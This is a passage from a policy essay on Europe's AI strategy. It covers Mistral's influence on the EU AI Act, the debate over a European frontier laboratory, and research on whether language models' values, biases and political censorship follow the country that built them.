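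The three governments did not get what they asked for, because the agreement of December 2023 kept binding duties and two tiers. But it set the threshold for systemic risk at 10^25 operations, a level the Commission thought only OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini had reached. It also gave open-source models the exemptions now in Article 53. Both changes suited Mistral at the time. President Macron still complained a few days later that Europe was regulating things it would then fail to produce, and France was among the last governments to accept the final text, in February 2024.

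Mistral was probably not the only cause. Italy joined France and Germany without a developer of similar importance, and large American companies had been lobbying for a similar outcome. France has long favoured industrial policy, and the German government included a party that disliked new regulation. Still, the French government probably would not have fought so hard over foundation models if France had only bought them, because it would have had no developer like Mistral to lose.

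Later that month, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which invested €15 million. This angered members of the European Parliament who had been told that lighter rules would protect an independent European company. The sum was small and Mistral remained independent, but the episode shows why a government should be careful about treating a company's interests as the country's. In July 2025, Mistral's chief executive joined other business leaders in asking for a two-year pause in the Act, but the company agreed that same month to sign the Code of Practice.

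South Korea may be another example. While its government was preparing to apply its AI law, it was also paying national teams to build large models. It set the law's computing threshold at ten times the EU's, which was more computing than any Korean developer had used to train a model. Korea may simply have copied the existing American figure, but a government that wanted both a safety law and a national champion would probably have made the same choice.

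These cases complicate the argument for building frontier models, which assumes that a European developer would carry European norms abroad. In 2023, the prospect of having such a developer led three large member states to ask for weaker norms at home. Governments would have a stronger reason to do so again if they had spent hundreds of billions on a much bigger developer and owned part of it. They would also have to decide whether the AI Office could order their own company to withdraw a model.

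One counterargument is that rules may be unrealistic if no European company has to follow them, and a domestic developer can tell legislators which ones are. OECD's *Frontier AI Initiative* (2026) lists both developing and governing frontier AI among the aims of the EU initiative it describes. A non-profit research laboratory could advise legislators with less commercial interest in the answer, though it would still want money and permission to train larger models.

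### A safer developer or one more competitor

Some people who worry about AI safety also object that a European frontier project would make a coordinated slowdown harder, because one more developer would have to agree to it. The leading companies already say that competition makes it harder for them to slow down, and Anthropic gave up its implied promise to pause partly on those grounds. Leicht's plan would also spread the leading companies' methods, since he describes hiring their researchers as a "somewhat legal" form of industrial espionage.

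A follower can still intensify competition. When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, President Trump called it a wake-up call for American industry, and American companies used it to argue for faster construction and lighter rules. A European model of similar quality might cause less alarm, because few Americans see Europe as a military rival. But Leicht expects American pressure against his project if it starts to succeed.

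The opposite view is that the race will continue anyway, and that it would be better if at least one participant answered to elected governments. A public developer could give the AI Office and Britain's institute every model to test before release, publish the results and accept a binding limit on what it would train. That would show other developers what was possible, much as Anthropic's first safety framework did. If the leading states negotiated a slowdown, Europe could also offer to slow its own project, which would give it more bargaining power than it would have as a regulator alone.

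The record so far gives this view little support. Mistral came last in the Future of Life Institute's safety ranking. Anthropic, which set out to be the safer competitor, influenced others but later weakened its own promise. A public developer's promise to be safer would be more credible if governments wrote the testing and release conditions into the project's founding agreement, before anyone had a model to protect.

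The worry about racing depends heavily on a project's size. A project on Leicht's scale would take a large share of the world's chips, which might briefly slow its competitors but would also create a third centre of frontier development. EFAI is too small to change the leaders' plans unless it finds a much better design. If it does, its openness will matter more than its budget, because publishing the design would let outsiders inspect how the technology works and give every developer in the race the same advance. The seven governments have until the laboratory opens in 2027 to decide who may withhold such a result and on what grounds.

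## Do a model's values follow the country that built it?

One argument for a European frontier laboratory is that a model reflects the values of the country that built it. If so, Europeans who rely on American or Chinese models take in those countries' views on religion, family and politics. Researchers have tested the claim by asking models from different countries the same questions, and the results depend heavily on the topic.

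### Where values enter

Developers first train a model to predict text, and it picks up views that are common in that text. They then train it further on example answers and on judgements about which of two replies is better. Some developers also guide this later training with written rules for how the model should behave, such as OpenAI's published Model Spec. A business that deploys the model can then add its own instructions before each conversation.

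| Stage | Example of a choice about values | Who can make it |
|---|---|---|
| First training on text | Leaving out state propaganda | Whoever trains the model from scratch |
| Later training on preferred answers | Rewarding replies that respect religious teaching | The developer, or anyone who retrains an open-weight model |
| Written rules | Which political requests to refuse | The developer, or anyone who retrains an open-weight model |
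| Instructions at deployment | Answering from local norms | Any business customer, within the developer's limits |

Only the first choice requires building a model, and the model doesn't have to be at the frontier. The Latvian company Tilde filtered Russian-language web text before training its model. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) explains that Russian law suppresses opposing views on subjects such as LGBT rights, so ordinary Russian web text overstates support for the government's position. A buyer can't remove such text from a model that has already been trained on it.

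Chinese state media can influence a model's answers even when the developer is American. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues searched a public collection of training text and found that 1.64 percent of its Chinese documents matched media that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. The share reached 24 percent among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions. The researchers then gave Llama 2, a Meta model, extra training on such media. After training on as few as 6,400 documents, the model gave a more pro-government answer than the original Llama 2 nearly 80 percent of the time when asked in Chinese.

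Commercial models show a similar pattern. In a blind test, nine annotators judged a model's Chinese answer about China's leaders and institutions more favourable than its English one in 75 percent of comparisons. An audit of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 38 countries, reported by the political science website Good Authority, found that the less free a country's media, the more the model's answers in the local language favoured those in power. That result is only a correlation, but together with the Llama experiment it suggests that a government can influence foreign models by controlling its own press. Answers in small languages may be most exposed to this influence, since state media makes up as much as 17.8 percent of web data in Uyghur, according to *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026).

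Language alone does not explain why some models describe China more favourably than others. In a comparison of nine newer models, DeepSeek V4 Pro gave the most favourable answers about China in both English and Chinese.

### Political figures and private morals

*Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known evidence that origin matters. The researchers asked 19 models to describe 3,991 politically relevant people, such as Edward Snowden, in up to six languages. In a new conversation, they showed each description to the model that had written it and asked how favourably the description's author viewed the person. The first request gave no hint that the test was about opinions, so it resembled ordinary use.

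American models answering in English were more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, while Chinese models answering in Chinese were more favourable to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. That comparison changes both the language and the developer's country. The researchers also found that region had an effect when they averaged across languages, but they did not try to identify its cause. The published version, *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, adds that a developer's region affects its training data, supported languages and moderation all at once, which makes these influences hard to separate.

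Models from the same country also differed, so country of origin explains only part of a model's values. Google's Gemini was more favourable than xAI's Grok to people associated with equality and environmentalism, and Alibaba's model was friendlier than Baidu's to the United States and Europe.

Older research gives models questions from the World Values Survey, which asks people in dozens of countries about religion, family and politics. Early studies found that OpenAI's models answered most like people in countries culturally close to the United States, but they included almost no models built elsewhere. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten Chinese and ten American models on 19 survey questions about whether acts such as divorce and euthanasia are justifiable, and compared their answers with those of 2,808 Chinese and 2,357 American people.

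All the models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. On a similarity scale with a maximum of 1, their answers were about 0.30 closer to those of the American participants than to those of the Chinese ones. This gap was only 0.03 smaller for Chinese models than for American models. Asking in Chinese or telling the model it was Chinese narrowed the gap only slightly. A second questionnaire, on moral foundations such as loyalty and purity, gave a similar result but is weaker evidence, because the average Chinese answers were also slightly closer to individual Americans than to individual Chinese people.

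This pattern also appears in models built outside China. *Toward Responsible and Epistemically Grounded Multilingual LLMs for Computational Social Science* (2026) describes a test that compared ten models with the values of 20 countries. The models fitted American values better than those of their home countries, wherever their developers were based. The paper suggests that this is because English text dominates the training data.

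Buyl and Haslett may both be right because they asked about different things. A Chinese developer has strong reasons to control its model's answers about a Hong Kong activist and few to control its answers about divorce. If nobody intervenes, the answers probably reflect the views in the model's training text, and developers everywhere use much of the same text.

### Do European models fit Europeans better?

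In *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) compared ten models with 50,116 people who had answered the European Social Survey. For each question, they took the distance between the model's answer and the person's, divided it by the number of options, and subtracted the result from 1. If a person chose 2 on a five-point scale and the model chose 4, the score was 1 − 2/5 = 0.6.

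Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest average, 0.745. Mistral's Large model scored 0.708, but its newer Medium 3.5 scored about 0.58, roughly the same as GPT-5.5 and below DeepSeek V4 at 0.608. The two Mistral models were further apart than Mistral Large and DeepSeek. The researchers asked only in English, and their scoring method favours middling answers, which are never very far from anyone's. Even so, the results show no sign that a European developer automatically produces a model that agrees with Europeans. The models also matched richer and better-educated Europeans more closely than others, so a European developer would still have to decide which Europeans to represent.

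*MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, measured how positively models wrote about constitutional values such as freedom. One of its two scoring methods ranked European models first on most values, followed by American and then Chinese ones. But that method also rated small models highest, while the other rated them lowest, so it is unclear what either measures. Models from every region rarely wrote negatively about these values.

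A developer's deliberate effort to shape a model's values may matter more than where the model is built. Teuken, a small German model, was one of the clearest outliers in the study by Buyl and colleagues. Its developers aimed to reflect European values better than English-centred models do, and it stood out as progressive when it answered in French and Spanish.

### What questionnaires miss

Survey questions are a poor substitute for real conversations. Models can change their answers when researchers reorder the options or reword the question, and some refuse the most revealing questions. Five of Haslett's twenty models refused to answer some items, such as whether abortion is justifiable, so the main comparison on that survey left them out.

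*Calibrated to Whom?* (Asseri and Asseri, 2026) collected 288,000 answers from a single model, JEV, using eight versions of the request. When the request described the respondent as Saudi instead of American, the answers moved in the expected direction. In English, the shift covered 87 percent of the reference difference between the two countries, but in Arabic it covered only 62 percent. On one dimension, long-term orientation, the answers moved in the opposite direction. The respondent's age changed the answers about as much as nationality did.

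*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) argues that models' apparent Western lean may reflect the survey used to measure it more than their training. Researchers usually ask a model ten questions in English and reduce its answers to a point on a two-dimensional map.

People's answers to value questionnaires can also be a poor guide to what they prioritize in a specific situation. In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) asked more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore to fill in value questionnaires and to say which values should come first in concrete situations, such as family disputes. The questionnaires predicted those priorities only weakly. A model could therefore match a country's survey results and still give advice that people there find wrong.

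### National models on local questions

*Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct comparison of sovereign models with foreign ones. It tested ten models on multiple-choice questions in six languages, taken from sources such as citizenship tests and school exams. The table shows the percentage each model got right. Llama 3 is a small American model that two of the national teams retrained.

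| Language | Regional model | Its score | OpenAI's GPT-4o | Llama 3 (8B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | Qwen2-72B (Alibaba) | 85 | 82 | 46 |
| French | Mistral-123B | 95 | 98 | 82 |
| Korean | HyperClovaX (Naver) | 72 | 88 | 38 |
| Norwegian | Nordic-Llama3-8B (AI Sweden) | 61 | 95 | 62 |
| Thai | Typhoon-Llama3-8B (SCBX) | 46 | 73 | 47 |

Only the Chinese model outscored GPT-4o for its own country. The Swedish and Thai models, which were versions of Llama retrained on local text, scored about a point below the original Llama. But both were far smaller than GPT-4o, and all of these models are now old. HyperClovaX looks better when people judge its writing. Native speakers rated its continuation of a Korean novel a better cultural fit than GPT-4o's, by 4.7 to 4.3 out of 5, though they preferred GPT-4o's answers to questions about social customs. Chae and colleagues had only 15 raters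 for all six languages.

The exam questions also test knowledge, which is different from values. American models know less than Chinese ones about traditional Chinese culture, according to *The performances of the Chinese and U.S. Large Language Models* (2026), but a model can describe a ritual accurately without giving advice that respects it. Multilingual ability doesn't guarantee agreement with local values either. *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026) cites a comparison in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese that found no consistent link between the two.

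*Beyond Cultural Knowledge* (Altinisik, Mubarek and colleagues, 2026), a more recent test of Arabic models, comes closer to ordinary use. It collected 1,623 requests for advice and opinions on subjects where Arab and Western expectations differ. Native speakers from five Arab countries rated how appropriate the answers were on a scale of 1 to 5, giving 29,214 ratings in total. Fanar, a Qatari model, averaged 3.83 and Google's Gemini 3.1 averaged 3.84. GPT-5 averaged 3.55, ahead of the Saudi model Allam at 3.47 and the Emirati model Jais at 3.06.

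Gemini and Fanar tied but had different faults. Raters who gave Gemini low marks often complained of a secular or Western framing, or of treating a question as open when they considered it settled. Those who gave Fanar low marks more often complained of errors, such as misquoted verses and invented sayings of the Prophet. Fanar's home institute ran the study, and most of the requests came from conversations in which users had objected to Fanar's own answers, so it is unclear which model the choice of questions favored.

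The researchers then added one sentence telling the models to answer from Arab cultural norms. A scoring program trained on the human ratings estimated that Gemini rose to 4.57 and GPT-5 to 4.15, above every Arabic model. Fanar still led GPT-5 only on alcohol, gambling and other prohibited conduct. If that estimate is right, a customer in Doha can get most of the benefit of a national model by writing one instruction.

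The same method can also undo a national model's values. A routine instruction to answer clearly and objectively lowered Allam's score by 0.68 points. The scores reflect what the raters considered appropriate, and the same answer sometimes received both a 1 and a 5. A government that writes the instruction is choosing among its own citizens' views, whether or not it built the model.

### What Chinese models refuse

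A model's values reflect the country that built it most clearly where the state has told developers what to do. China's rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require models to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibit content that undermines national unity or incites subversion. Companies must pass a security assessment before offering many services to the public, and inspectors check how models answer politically sensitive questions.

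*Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 percent of the questions, DeepSeek about 36 percent and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 percent. No model from outside China refused more than 3 percent. Some answers were false, including one that described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel peace laureate, as a Japanese scientist.

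The gap between Chinese and foreign models was much smaller on 30 less sensitive topics, so weaker technology can't fully explain the gap on sensitive ones. ChatGLM, the one Chinese model released before the rules took effect, refused only 10 percent of the time. That suggests the rules may have increased refusals, but ChatGLM also came from an academic group, and Pan and Xu do not claim to have shown that the rules caused the refusals.

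A sharper test is to change only the country in a request. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) wrote 216 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and set each in China, a foreign democracy or an invented place. Four Chinese models refused 86 percent of the requests set in China, 24 percent of those set in a foreign democracy and 28.5 percent of those set in an invented place. Moonshot's Kimi, for instance, helped to organise a petition in a Canadian city but refused when the city was Chinese.

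The models refused 60 percent of requests to organise people and 33 percent of requests to express an opinion. They even refused more than half of the requests to organise support for the government. This matches earlier research on Chinese censorship, which found that officials worry more about collective action than about criticism. When the researchers asked three of the models to classify the requests instead of fulfilling them, the models correctly labelled criticism alone as not mobilisation 95 percent of the time, so confusion does not explain the refusals.

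American models were also more cautious about China, refusing 23 percent of requests about it and almost none of the others. Comparing each Chinese model's responses across subjects gives strong evidence that the subject matters, but it can't show whether the law, the training text or the company's own caution caused the difference.

Counting refusals misses quieter forms of control. The models in Liu's study hedged or sent users to official channels in 23 percent of political answers in Chinese, compared with 2 percent in English. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found that DeepSeek seldom refused outright and more often left out or reframed sensitive material. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) found some censorship in every group of models it tested, whether Western, Chinese or Russian, mostly tailored to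 each provider's home audience.

### Do the limits travel with the weights?

Some other countries' national projects now build on Chinese open-weight models, including the Emirati K2 Think and a version of Singapore's model that Yao and colleagues list as Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5. A country can therefore pay for a sovereign model that still inherits Chinese political limits.

How many of its developer's restrictions a model keeps when someone else runs it depends on where the developer put them. A filter on the company's own servers no longer applies, but a refusal learned in training stays in the weights. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research in which DeepSeek R1's censorship persisted across languages and passed to models distilled from it (trained on its outputs). Most users abroad would seldom notice a refusal to discuss Tiananmen Square. The 24 percent refusal rate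 for politics in a foreign democracy matters more to them because it affects, for example, someone in Atlanta who wants help with a petition.

Retraining can remove at least some of this. In February 2025 Perplexity, an American search company, released a version of R1 that it had retrained on about 40,000 prompts covering roughly 300 topics censored in China. Perplexity reported that the model then answered questions on those topics and kept its reasoning ability. But Perplexity had to know which topics to include, and it is harder to notice what a model leaves out than when it refuses to answer. A team retraining Qwen to improve its Thai or Malay has no particular reason to look for omissions or refusals.

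Retraining doesn't always move a model towards the intended culture. In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, AceGPT, which its developers had retrained on Arabic text, did not move towards Arab values, but it answered the survey so badly that this is weak evidence. Chinese developers also don't all produce models with the same values. In *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026), Qwen closely matched Chinese values, while DeepSeek resembled American models in its low acceptance of hierarchy.

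### States as buyers

In July 2025 President Trump signed an order on "woke AI" that directs federal agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. It names diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that developers should not build into these models. The order covers only what agencies buy, whereas China's rules cover services offered to the public. A developer can also comply partly by disclosing its instructions and rules for the model, without retraining it. It is unclear whether the order has changed the answers that other customers get.

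Any large buyer could copy the method. A European education ministry could specify how a model should handle religion or history, test several suppliers and reject those that fail. But it would have to define what it wanted, and Buyl and colleagues warn that a demand for "neutrality" is open to political abuse because nobody can define the term neutrally. The ministry would also need to keep testing, since the supplier could replace the model the following month, unless it ran an open-weight model on its own computers.

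This gives the ministry control over what its own schools use. It doesn't help pupils in Brazil unless the supplier makes the change for everyone. A national model has the same limitation if only its own country uses it.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

Researchers could vary the starting model, the later training and the language independently. They would start with an American and a Chinese open-weight model of similar size, both without later training. They would train three separate copies of each, one on example answers written by people in the United States, one on answers from China and one on answers from Brazil, all to the same questions. They would then question the six resulting models in English, Chinese and Portuguese, with some requests differing only in the country, as Liu's did. Native speakers would rate the advice without knowing which model wrote it.

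If the answers depended mainly on the starting model, the first training would matter most, and Europe would have a better reason to build its own model. If they depended on the example answers, retraining an open-weight model would be enough. If they depended on the language of the question, the text available in that language would matter more than who built or retrained the model.

Altinisik and colleagues have done part of this for Arabic. When they replaced culturally aware later training with a culturally neutral set, scores fell for every starting model. The Arabic model's score fell the most, ending below that of a Western model with its developer's ordinary later training. This suggests that later training matters more than origin, at least for one culture and one kind of advice. The full version would cost very little compared with a frontier training run, and EFAI or a university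 with time on a public supercomputer could do it before governments decide how much a European model's values are worth.
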